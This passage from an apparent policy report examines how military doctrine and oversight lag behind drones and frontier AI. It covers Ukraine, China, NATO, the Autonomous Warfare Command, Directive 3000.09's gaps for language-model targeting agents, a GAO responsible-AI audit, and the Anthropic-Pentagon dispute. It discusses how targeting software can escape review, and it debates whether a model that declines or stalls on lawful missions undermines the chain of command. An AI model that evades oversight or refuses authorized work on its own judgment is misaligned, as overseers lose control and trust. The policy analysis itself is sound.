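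Steckler finds that the vast majority of unmanned systems in the war are far from autonomous and that each still needs at least one pilot. The main advance is terminal guidance like the Switchblade's, which keeps a drone on its chosen target after the radio link fails. One Ukrainian company sells it for $300 a drone. AI-assisted navigation reportedly raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A drone with terminal guidance would be semi-autonomous under the American directive. In January 2026, the company's chief executive called the state of swarming, in which groups of drones coordinate their own movements, "overstated."

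Ruzic disagrees in part, writing that Russian target-selection software works without meaningful human review. The two accounts may describe different stages of an attack. An operator can send a Lancet to an area where another drone has spotted a vehicle, and the Lancet's software can then pick out the vehicle. How to classify that attack depends on whether the operator chose the vehicle or only the area. The Ukrainian and Russian militaries are therefore trying to make their doctrine keep up with large numbers of cheap drones more than with autonomous machines.

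It is also unclear how much of this other countries can copy. Ruzic thinks peacetime forces could adopt specific practices, such as placing engineers with units, but not Ukraine's tolerance for risk, which depends on a threat to the country's existence.

### China

Chinese military writers have discussed AI at length, though their military has not used it in a major war. They call future conflict "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would help with every step from sensing to deciding and attacking. One version is the "dissipative warfare" that Wang Ronghui described in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, in May 2023 and again in more practical terms in September 2025. Ruzic summarizes its aim as keeping an enemy's military, political and economic systems in growing disorder, partly by acting faster than the enemy can complete its human reviews, certifications and audits.

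If Wang's articles in a military newspaper count as doctrine, China's doctrinal lag is negative, since they came before any operational use. But the articles do not bind commanders, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether schools teach them. In the terms used for American texts, they are closer to an operating concept. Ruzic calls them doctrine but concedes that the account of Chinese institutions relies on inference from what outsiders can observe. The observable evidence includes an exercise off Zhuhai in March 2026 in which a group of uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted together. Steckler adds that China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in enemy algorithms.

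Chinese military writers resemble the Soviet theorists in Adamsky's study, but China has the commercial technology and factories that the Soviet Union lacked. They still lack the evidence that Ukrainian pilots produce every day. Early writing about intelligentized war may prove as far ahead of its time as AirLand Battle or as wrong as the Pentomic division, and exercises alone will not show which.

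Wang's idea also affects the argument over Western oversight. If Chinese planners regard human review as a weakness to exploit, American officers can cite that view as a reason to cut it. The Minab strike, in which commanders skipped a review and hit a school, suggests that cutting review is dangerous. An enemy that corrupts data would also benefit if American forces stopped checking their records.

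### NATO

NATO's members own nearly all of its forces and have to agree on any change. In 2021, the alliance's leaders declared that it needed to master emerging technologies. The war in Ukraine increased this existing concern. NATO's Strategic Concept of June 2022, adopted four months after Russia's full-scale invasion, promised more investment in these technologies and was the first Strategic Concept to name China as a challenge. Both texts are closer to strategy than to doctrine, because they state priorities but include no instructions for how a brigade should use a drone.

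Herzog and Kunertova, who interviewed officials in Brussels, found reasons to expect slow progress after that. The United States spends several times as much on emerging technology as all of Europe, and members disagree about how far to confront China. European trade with China also makes some governments reluctant to restrict technology with both civilian and military uses. They called inertia "a daunting, but surmountable, hurdle". They wrote in 2024, before most of the drone lessons from Ukraine had reached the alliance.

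NATO's strength is its common technical and operational standards, which members have spent decades agreeing on so that their forces can work together. These standards could spread a good drone tactic to many armies at once. Ruzic reports that NATO doctrine is starting to include lessons about drone swarms and decision-support software. Members are also learning outside the usual channels. In July 2025, Ukraine invited foreign manufacturers to try their weapons at the front through its "Test in Ukraine" program, and German companies now send software updates directly to the war zone. A British minister has called for cutting procurement from six years to two. Companies and a few officials are learning from these arrangements faster than the alliance, which can revise its doctrine only when enough members accept the change.

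### American drones before the new command

American units have also learned a lot in the field. In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq, called ODIN, paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. A former commander of the brigade involved told Steckler that missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time when the two worked together, compared with 80 percent when they worked alone. Those figures are a participant's recollection, but other officers also saw the pairing as a new way of fighting.

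The Army took eight years to build on this, and did so badly. From 2014 it placed the Shadow, an aging reconnaissance drone, in Apache squadrons, mostly to find targets for the helicopters. The Shadow launched too slowly and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Infantry brigades had valued it for gathering intelligence, but a former operator said that aviation units considered it "just a liability". Some units left it behind when they deployed. The Army kept the program until 2025, and Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, says that commitment to it helped the squadron win an award as the top aviation battalion in 2021.

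This record is evidence against the simple view that militaries refuse new ideas. The Army adopted the drone and then ignored the units that said it did not work, because officers advanced by reporting success. Rosen is right to look at careers, but here career incentives protected a bad method after it was adopted. The case also supports Kuo's worry that enthusiasts discount poor results. Grissom's theory explains the success of 2006 but not why that success did not spread.

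Replicator was the first large attempt by the Pentagon's civilian leaders to field autonomous systems faster. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the program had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. Hicks had used the services' existing money to avoid creating new bureaucracy. The services then required the Replicator team to use their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft. Separate offices managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition.

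Replicator came with no new doctrine or organization, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. Civilian pressure produced some drones but not the change in doctrine Posen would expect. The Pentagon's civilian-controlled reconnaissance office had a similar result in the 1990s. Posen could reply that Hicks never really overruled the services. The program let the organizations it was meant to speed up keep the money and choose the weapons.

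The Pentagon has since tried to remove that obstacle. It has replaced its program offices with portfolio executives who each control a whole family of weapons, and in 2026 it gave unmanned systems a portfolio manager. One person can now be responsible for both a drone and its warhead, which was not the case under Replicator. The reform has little to do with Posen's or Rosen's arguments, because it changes who buys weapons, not who gets promoted or how units fight. Steckler warns that consolidation doesn't guarantee speed. A single office has run the F-35 fighter program since 2001, and the program has still had more than ten years of delays.

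### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a much larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would gather the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that it would be the twelfth combatant command. Combatant commands direct forces from all the services. This one would also have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers to buy and organize that normally belong to the services themselves. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up a component command.

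The internal memo that Vincent obtained sets these dates:

- by 4 December 2026, direct the services on career fields for robotics
- by 31 December 2026, confer with Congress on the command's powers
- by 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start its work

The command's origins fit Posen's theory well. A civilian leader announced it, and the two people in charge come from outside the usual hierarchy. Owen West is a former Goldman Sachs energy trader and Marine veteran, and Max Strasiser is an enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth, and they look a lot like Posen's mavericks with a civilian patron. Posen's theory also involves a defeat, which is missing here. The Pentagon seems to be reacting mainly to what drones have done in Ukraine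 and the Middle East, which is closer to Zisk's officers watching a rival than to an army recovering from a disaster.

The robotics career fields are an example of the mechanism Rosen described. They would give drone officers a recognized specialty, and the component commands should create senior posts for them. But Rosen doubted that civilians could create a promotion path, and the low promotion rates of Air Force drone pilots suggest how one could fail. Creating a career field does not ensure that promotion boards will advance the officers in it. The first commander will almost certainly have risen in another specialty, as Moffett did before leading naval aviation.

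The two theories predict different outcomes after October 2027. If Posen is right, doctrine should change soon after the command opens, even if its leaders are former pilots and infantry officers. If Rosen is right, a first manual may appear quickly but will not change how the services fight until robotics specialists start to become colonels and generals, probably in the 2030s. The promotion rates of the first robotics officers would be the earliest useful evidence. None of the milestones that Vincent reported sets a date for doctrine, so the command could meet its schedule and still leave units without doctrine, like those that received Replicator's drones.

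Whether the command outlasts Hegseth depends partly on Congress, because a new combatant command requires a statute. The memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate, but a later secretary could take them back. U.S. Special Operations Command has its own buying powers because Congress legislated for it in 1986, over the objections of senior officers. A rushed command without a statute would be easier to undo, and Kuo might see that as an advantage.

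Kuo's theory gives little reason to expect harm from a shortage of money, since US defense appropriations reached about $1 trillion in 2026 and the administration has asked for $1.5 trillion for the next year. But in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its operational testing office and 80 percent to the office's budget. The British army of the 1930s ran exercises that contradicted its tank officers, though the results were ignored, while the Pentagon may have fewer people to produce such results in the first place.

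### What else slows adoption

The theories concern people and organizations, but doctrine is only one of the things that delay autonomous weapons. The Carnegie study sorts the obstacles into eight groups. The table's last column is a judgment about whether better doctrine would help with each.

| Barrier in the Carnegie study | Example | Would new doctrine help? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection models that run on small devices do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | No |
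| Cultural inertia | The Army kept the Shadow in Apache squadrons until 2025 | Partly |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the Switchblade purchase | No |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk drone | No |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | No |
| Testing requirements | The Fire Scout drone helicopter flew within about a year of its contract but was cleared for operations only in 2019 | No |
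| Integration | Replicator gave units drones without guidance | Yes |
| Oversight constraints | No rules of engagement exist for autonomous systems | Partly |

The industrial problem is the hardest to solve with an order, and even excellent doctrine would do little for an army that could not buy enough drones to follow it. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules limit Chinese parts in weapons. That is one company's estimate, but wages also differ widely. A Ukrainian drone maker pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what comparable American workers earn. In the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, a Ukrainian company and its British partner scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

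Doctrine matters most for integration. A defense official told Steckler that a US warship captain fighting Houthi forces near Yemen in 2024 delayed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Steckler attributes the delay to a lack of doctrine and training. The captain may have been prudent, since changing a ship's software during a fight is risky, but clear guidance would have made the choice easier. American training is also limited. The Army's new course on attack drones lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers think three months is the minimum. Without doctrine that defines the purpose of a drone unit, the Army has no good way to decide how long the course should be.

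Steckler argues that a war for national survival would remove most of the barriers, but that by then it might be too late to build factories and rewrite doctrine. Ukraine's experience supports the first part of this argument, but the American record in the Iran war suggests that a simple design, a small supplier and an existing way to pay can bring a drone into service quickly without a national emergency. In the summer of 2025, before the war, a small company called SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, through a program that had existed since 2022. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

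The study shows convincingly that doctrine isn't the only obstacle, but it can't show how much delay each obstacle causes. Its categories overlap, it doesn't estimate the delay in months, and some of its best evidence comes from officials explaining why their own program fell short. Drones were also chosen as a hard case because they combine software, manufacturing and training.

Software alone faces fewer of these barriers, as Steckler acknowledges. Putting Claude into Maven required no new factory, and Claude went from a classified network to use in a major air campaign in about 15 months. Replicator took two years to deliver a few hundred drones. Slow drone production gives doctrine writers time to prepare, but they had no comparable delay with language models.

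## How gaps in doctrine affect oversight of frontier AI

Language models reached American headquarters before doctrine covered them, and the delay affects oversight as well as training. Most of the military's AI rules apply to a named kind of system, so officials must recognize that a new system is of that kind before anyone has to review it, test it or tell Congress about it.

### From category to Congress

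Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and it excludes some of those, including mines and cyber tools. Unarmed drones and other autonomous systems that are not weapons also fall outside it. Under the directive, a weapon that selects its own targets goes to senior review unless an exemption applies.

In the review, the three senior officials may not approve a weapon for fielding until they have seen how it performed in realistic trials. For a major program, the Pentagon's director of operational testing must also report the results to Congress before full production begins. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the need is urgent, but the law requires the department to notify Congress of such waivers.

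If officials decide that a system is not a weapon, this review process never starts. Nobody has to ask who selects the targets, senior officials don't review the system, and the deputy secretary has no review to waive. Congress receives no notice either, because the notice law covers waivers and none was needed.

Weapons exempt from review must still follow the testing rules. The directive also calls for the department's procurement rules to require owners to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. That document stays inside the Pentagon unless someone asks for it, so legislators can learn that the deputy secretary waived a review but may never learn that a program office decided none was needed.

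### Two systems for one brigade

Suppose an Army brigade wants two new systems. The first is a loitering munition that flies to an area its operator chooses, searches for armored vehicles and, without asking for approval, attacks the ones it identifies. The second is an AI agent built on a commercial language model. It reads drone reports and intercepted messages and drafts a list of vehicles to attack, and an officer accepts or rejects each entry. The table shows how Directive 3000.09 applies to each system.

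| Step | Loitering munition | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a weapon system? | Yes | Probably not, because it fires nothing |
| Who selects the targets? | The munition | Formally, the officer |
| Does an exemption apply? | No, because it attacks vehicles with lethal force and does not defend a base, ship or vehicle | The question does not arise |
| Before development | Three senior officials examine the design, the test plan and an early legal opinion | Nothing |
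| Testing | Realistic trials against enemy countermeasures, with a search for unexpected behavior | Nothing |
| Before fielding | Three senior officials check the results, the final legal review, training and doctrine | Nothing |
| Urgent need | The deputy secretary can waive the review, and the department must notify Congress | Nobody needs a waiver, so nobody sends a notice |
| Later changes | A substantial change to algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review | The supplier can deliver a new model without a review |

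Besides checking the munition's accuracy, reviewers would have to confirm that its method of choosing targets accounts for the people and objects it is not supposed to hit, that programmers can correct it quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody is monitoring its data and surroundings for changes. The agent needs the same checks. It might draw on a database full of old records, like the one behind the Minab strike, but the directive does not assign anyone to watch for this.

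The directive's definition of fielding covers prototypes as well as finished products, so a program office can't avoid review by calling the munition an experiment once soldiers use it in operations. It can, however, avoid review by changing the design so that the operator has to pick each vehicle, which makes the munition semi-autonomous. A service can ask the department's working group on autonomous weapons whether the directive applies to the agent. But the group gives that advice on request, so a service that has no doubt about whether the directive applies has no reason to consult it.

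The exclusion matters most if the brigade combines the agent with an ordinary munition such as the Switchblade. The agent finds and ranks the vehicles, the officer approves the list, and the munitions fly to the vehicles on it. The munition is exempt from senior review because it is semi-autonomous, and the directive doesn't cover the agent at all. Together they do almost everything the autonomous munition does, and the only difference is that an officer approves the targets, which could take just a quick click.

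The directive excludes software that is not part of a weapon, for good reasons. The Pentagon uses AI for many things that harm nobody when they fail, and under secretaries and other senior officials have too little time to approve a program that schedules truck repairs. An officer with enough time and an independent source of information may also be a better safeguard than a committee that met two years earlier. But an error in a target list can get the wrong people killed, just as a faulty missile seeker can.

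The agent is still subject to some rules. The law of war applies to the officer who approves the list, and the department's 2020 AI ethical principles apply to its AI generally. One principle calls for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout its life.

A gap in doctrine creates a gap in oversight because it leaves testers without a standard to test against. Doctrine would set out which staff should consult an AI agent, for what kind of target, and what they must check themselves. Without it, testers can measure whether the agent writes accurate summaries but can't tell whether it is good enough for a use that nobody has defined.

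### GAO's audit of the responsible-AI plan

The Pentagon oversees software like the agent mainly through its responsible-AI program, which is supposed to turn the ethical principles into working procedures. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned them to offices across the department. The Government Accountability Office's report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 after a two-year audit, examined how far the work had got.

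The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the services and defense agencies are supposed to carry it out. The office lost some standing during the audit. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead.

GAO surveyed ten organizations: five armed services, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI between June and August 2025. The results, which EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* sets out, were mixed:

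- Nine had set up or begun to set up an oversight body in their guidance.
- Seven had taken steps toward actual oversight activities.
- Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four reported that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible-AI tenets.

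The organizations were better at creating committees than at writing requirements. The weak requirements are the most worrying result, because a committee needs a standard to check a system against. Three of the projects included weapons for seeing through camouflage or recognizing targets, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

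As GAO warned, ten cases are too few to describe the whole department. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. GAO also asked whether procedures existed, so its findings do not show that any system failed.

The department authorized ten positions for the responsible-AI division in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarizes the audit. In April 2026, when the plan was in its fourth year, 29 of its 64 tasks (45 percent) were unfinished.

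The responsible-AI council, the department's standing group for sharing problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI, so the gap was partly due to a small staff writing guidance instead of holding meetings. That left the main forum for coordinating safeguards idle from about when Claude reached a classified network until just after the Pentagon signed its contracts for AI agents.

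Officials from four organizations told GAO that they had problems during those months that collaboration would have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight system.

In its written answer, the Marine Corps said that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, which is where targeting staffs work. The Air Force wrote that the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent. A staff that wanted to apply the ethical principles to a targeting agent like the brigade's might therefore lack both the tools to examine it and the information those tools need.

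GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter that sets out its responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on similar problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce, and GAO still listed its earlier recommendations on that workforce as open in May 2026.

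The department agreed with both new recommendations in an email. The charter should be easy, but the staffing is harder because officials had already told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add people while the office was reorganizing. GAO has given no date by which it expects either change.

The department has also changed what it means by responsible AI, a program that began as limits on the military's own conduct. Under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, as GAO describes it, responsible AI includes using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", so the department now also demands that suppliers drop such constraints.

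### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, which makes Claude, would not drop two of its limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its account of the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. The two sides moved quickly:

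- On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept.
- On 26 February, Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in department systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days at the latest, which meant by 2 September.
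- On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider.

The determination came three days after the start of the war with Iran, in which American intelligence officers were using Claude alongside Maven.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, supplied most of the department's reasons. He cited the refusal itself and Anthropic's ability to change the model's safeguards and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to press reports that Anthropic put into the record, it had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the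 January raid that captured Maduro.

The government used two separate laws against Anthropic, and the company has won its case under one and lost under the other. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California set aside a supply chain risk designation made under an older procurement law, calling it "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire a competitor, but not to turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign, for example by ordering contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Michael responded in early September that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply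 chain risk, official says*.

The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition of risk. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law covers the danger that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation needs no bad motive, and that the question was what Anthropic does to the model, "not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's training shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the military can't keep using an old version forever.

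Judge Henderson disagreed. The law lists "manipulate" next to words like "sabotage", so Henderson read the word as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, and did not think Congress meant it to apply to a company that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. Henderson also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

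CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

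The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when the legal site Lawfare published Morse's (2026) *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands for now.

### When a contract does the work of a rule

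Anthropic's two prohibitions covered autonomous weapons and surveillance, where public rules were either missing or weaker than the company wanted. Directive 3000.09 permits lethal autonomous weapons that pass its review. It doesn't cover surveillance, which is governed by other laws, most of which Congress wrote before a program could read and connect millions of private records. By selling its model on these terms, Anthropic was in effect adding two rules that no legislature had passed.

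The terms had serious weaknesses as rules. They applied only to one supplier's product, and the Pentagon had contracts with several other suppliers. Outsiders could not read the contracts. Enforcement seems to have depended on Anthropic finding out about a use and asking about it, as the executive in the January episode reportedly did. Anthropic could also change the terms by itself, and it had already loosened them once.

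The terms did not cover the case that Directive 3000.09 misses, an agent that drafts a target list for an officer to approve. On any ordinary reading, that is not lethal autonomous warfare. American forces used Claude for related work in Iran while Anthropic and the department were arguing over full autonomy, which the directive already sends to senior officials. Neither side's text addressed how carefully an officer must check the model's suggestions.

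### The case against supplier limits

The most practical argument against supplier limits concerns reliability. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work when needed, and a supplier that objects to a mission can refuse support or train the next version to decline the task. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) takes the central point of the September ruling to be that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Even without a kill switch, a model that stalls on an ambiguous request may be enough to cause trouble, even if nobody at the company intended it.

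The democratic argument against such restrictions is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary and refuse money, but neither has any such hold over the chief executive of an AI company. If companies can use their terms to decide which lawful missions the military may carry out, then unelected people control part of defense policy. This objection would apply equally to a company that demanded more aggressive uses than the government wanted, so people who liked Anthropic's restrictions might not accept a different company's.

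President Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, follows similar reasoning. It requires AI to stay within the chain of command. Suppliers are outside that chain, so a contract that let a supplier veto a lawful mission would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. A military customer also cannot fully meet the memorandum's standard of controllability if only the supplier can retrain the model.

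Suppliers can reasonably reply that declining to sell a product for some purpose does not control what the government does, since the government can buy another product or build its own. Suppliers also know things about their products that the customer does not. If Anthropic thinks that Claude is too unreliable to choose whom to kill, that judgment is partly a technical warning, like a manufacturer's load limit for a crane. The Air Force's complaint to GAO about opaque proprietary models suggests that the military depends on its suppliers for this kind of knowledge.

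The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different things. Suppliers have a strong claim to set limits based on what their product can do reliably, and to disclose the evidence for those limits. They have a weaker claim to decide which lawful purposes are acceptable, because those limits belong in public law. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy removes both kinds of limit, and the law it relies on contains little about testing decision-support software. The department would have a stronger case for leaving these questions to the government if the government had answered them.

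### Does the lag slow deployment or help it escape review?

Some people who follow military AI argue that missing doctrine slows risky deployment, because commanders and program managers avoid systems that nobody has told them how to use. Others argue that it speeds deployment, because new systems can enter service before there is any rule to stop them.

The first claim has some support from the history of Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019, nearly seven years after the first edition, that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. This could mean that the vague procedure scared program managers away from autonomous weapons. Experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the second edition had made the process clear enough to follow, without adding major new limits. If they were right, the clearer rules made deployment easier, which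 implies that the vague ones had been holding it back.

The same fact has other explanations. The technology may not have been ready, in which case the rules made no difference. Or program offices may have designed their weapons to fit an exemption, keeping an operator's click so that they would not need the signatures. That would be a good outcome if the click represented a real decision, but otherwise it would be a way to avoid review. The number of reviews is not enough to tell which of these happened.

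The department believed that missing guidance slowed adoption. Its 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to speed adoption by overcoming uncertainty and hesitancy. The captain who put off a software update near Yemen showed this kind of hesitancy.

Language models fit the second claim better. American forces used Claude in the Iran war before the Pentagon replaced its 2018 targeting doctrine. Four of the ten organizations GAO reviewed had no requirements matching the system they chose. Some officers may have hesitated, but not enough to delay the model's use in the war.

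Missing doctrine ought to delay the weapons that the directive covers, which already get the most scrutiny, because approval requires adequate doctrine. Software outside the directive gets the least scrutiny, and missing doctrine delays it only if individual officers are cautious. The January 2026 strategy weakens that caution by putting speed first.

Gaps in doctrine also affect what people choose to build. A program office that wants a fast result has a reason to prefer a targeting agent with an officer approving its output over an autonomous munition, because the agent needs no senior signatures. This moves the difficult judgments into software that nobody outside the program has to examine, even though a person stays involved.

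A system can escape review without causing harm. Nobody has shown that reviewing Maven's language model would have saved the school in Minab, where officers reportedly bypassed existing warnings. Reviewers might have found that the software passed on old records without marking them as old, or they might have approved a sound program that people later misused.

The waiver law may provide better evidence on the first claim. If the department sends Congress many notices, the review is not delaying urgent weapons much, and if it sends none while the number of reviews rises, the system is probably working as intended. The second claim is harder to test because no comparable notice exists for software. GAO would have to repeat its survey with a larger sample and ask each organization when it wrote requirements for a language model and when its staff first used the model in an operation.

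## Proposals for keeping military AI rules current

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to training and doctrine among the weaknesses that the operations of 2026 exposed. The committee recommended about $1.07 trillion for defense, but a lack of money explains few of the delays in earlier cases. Most other proposals would change the rules themselves or what prompts officials to revise them.

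### Fixed review dates

The easiest remedy is a deadline. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, requires the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year. The directive's 2012 edition already had a ten-year expiry date, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* overlooks when it welcomes the memorandum as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Officials issued the second edition two months after that date, although no defeat or scandal had forced them to, so deadlines seem to work. But the officials changed little, which suggests that a deadline can make them reissue a text without rethinking it.

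A yearly review addresses the slow drafting cycle and the risk that nobody proposes a revision. The main objection comes from Senator Rounds, who expects any AI policy to be out of date within six months. If Rounds is right, the directive would be outdated for about half of each year even if officials always finished the review on time. They seem to have missed the first deadline, in September. Rounds's only suggestions to NOTUS were to keep up "as best you can" and watch what adversaries do.

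The objection is weaker if officials separate the parts of the directive that go out of date quickly from the rest. Test methods for the software could go in an annex that staff revise every few months, much as the Joint Staff makes small changes to its publications on a 100-day schedule.

Frequent reviews also give officials more chances to weaken a rule. Senator Gallego feared the first update would do this, because the memorandum's main aim is faster adoption. By contrast, Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supported congressional oversight in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* but predicted that the hard part would be loosening restrictions in time as the software improved. A fixed review date helps with either problem, but officials must still judge whether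 a rule is too loose or too strict.

Yearly reviews would keep weapons rules more current, but the rules would not apply to frontier AI unless the drafters also changed what the directive covers.

### Redrawing the definitions

CSIS says officials should also treat the software that commands a drone or munition as an autonomous weapon system. The directive's test for autonomy is based on what a system does, so software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and decides when to strike could meet it without being a weapon in the ordinary sense. According to CSIS, officials nevertheless look for autonomy in the drone or munition.

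CSIS describes the new scope inconsistently. Its proposed definition covers any agent, in a munition or in command software, that selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator". An agent that drafts a target list for an officer to approve would stay outside that definition, as it does now. But CSIS also says the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That would include Maven and the language models that work with it, and perhaps a program that plans refueling for bombers. Most of the AI that American targeting staffs use today fits the second description but not the first.

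The main objection to the wider version is the workload. The directive requires another senior review whenever a weapon's algorithms change substantially, and a supplier of language models may replace its product several times a year. Senior officials would either approve each version without much thought or hold up software that units need, and CSIS does not say how they should avoid this. CSIS also wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is learning from combat, so caution is not its main aim.

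Just Security favors updating the directive's definitions over overhauling it. One of its suggestions concerns the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, it is also unclear how much of the operator's original judgment still applies and who is responsible for an unlawful attack. A clearer rule would help commanders, but it would apply only to weapons.

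Just Security's other suggestion, which could cover frontier AI, is that the Pentagon decide how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. Just Security does not propose a category for them.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. In 2016, American diplomats told the United Nations that the right level of human judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates, so the phrase has to be flexible. Horowitz similarly says that the 2023 edition can adapt to new technology. This seems right for weapons. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. An American copy would need senior review under the existing text, whatever kind of AI it used. But flexible categories don't help with software that the directive excludes.

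In a paper dated November 2026, Lundgren and Wood argue that the debate over definitions never ends because definitions are tools, and people who want to regulate, ban or test a weapon need different ones. They would start from a broad base definition of an autonomous weapon and add details as needed, such as whether it is lethal or attacks people. A wide definition could then serve for safety testing, where including too much mostly adds paperwork, and a narrow one for a ban. But a program office would also have more definitions to choose from, and a reason to choose one that avoided a review.

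None of the historical cases suggests that better definitions speed up the development of doctrine. Definitions determine who must review a system, so changing them would narrow the oversight gap but do little to reduce the doctrinal lag.

CSIS offers a better-supported proposal for reducing the lag, which is to use new software in training and exercises from the first day so that doctrine develops alongside it. Its example is Delta, Ukrainian software that shows commanders what is happening on the battlefield and coordinates drones. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. Its developers added functions as soldiers asked for them, including live video and a way to tell friendly drones from enemy ones, and connected it to NATO systems only later. According to CSIS, American programs usually start with a grand concept and then spend years pushing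 it down to the users. The Ukrainian approach fits Grissom's account of change from below, though the war also kept soldiers asking for new functions.

### The 2027 defense authorization bill

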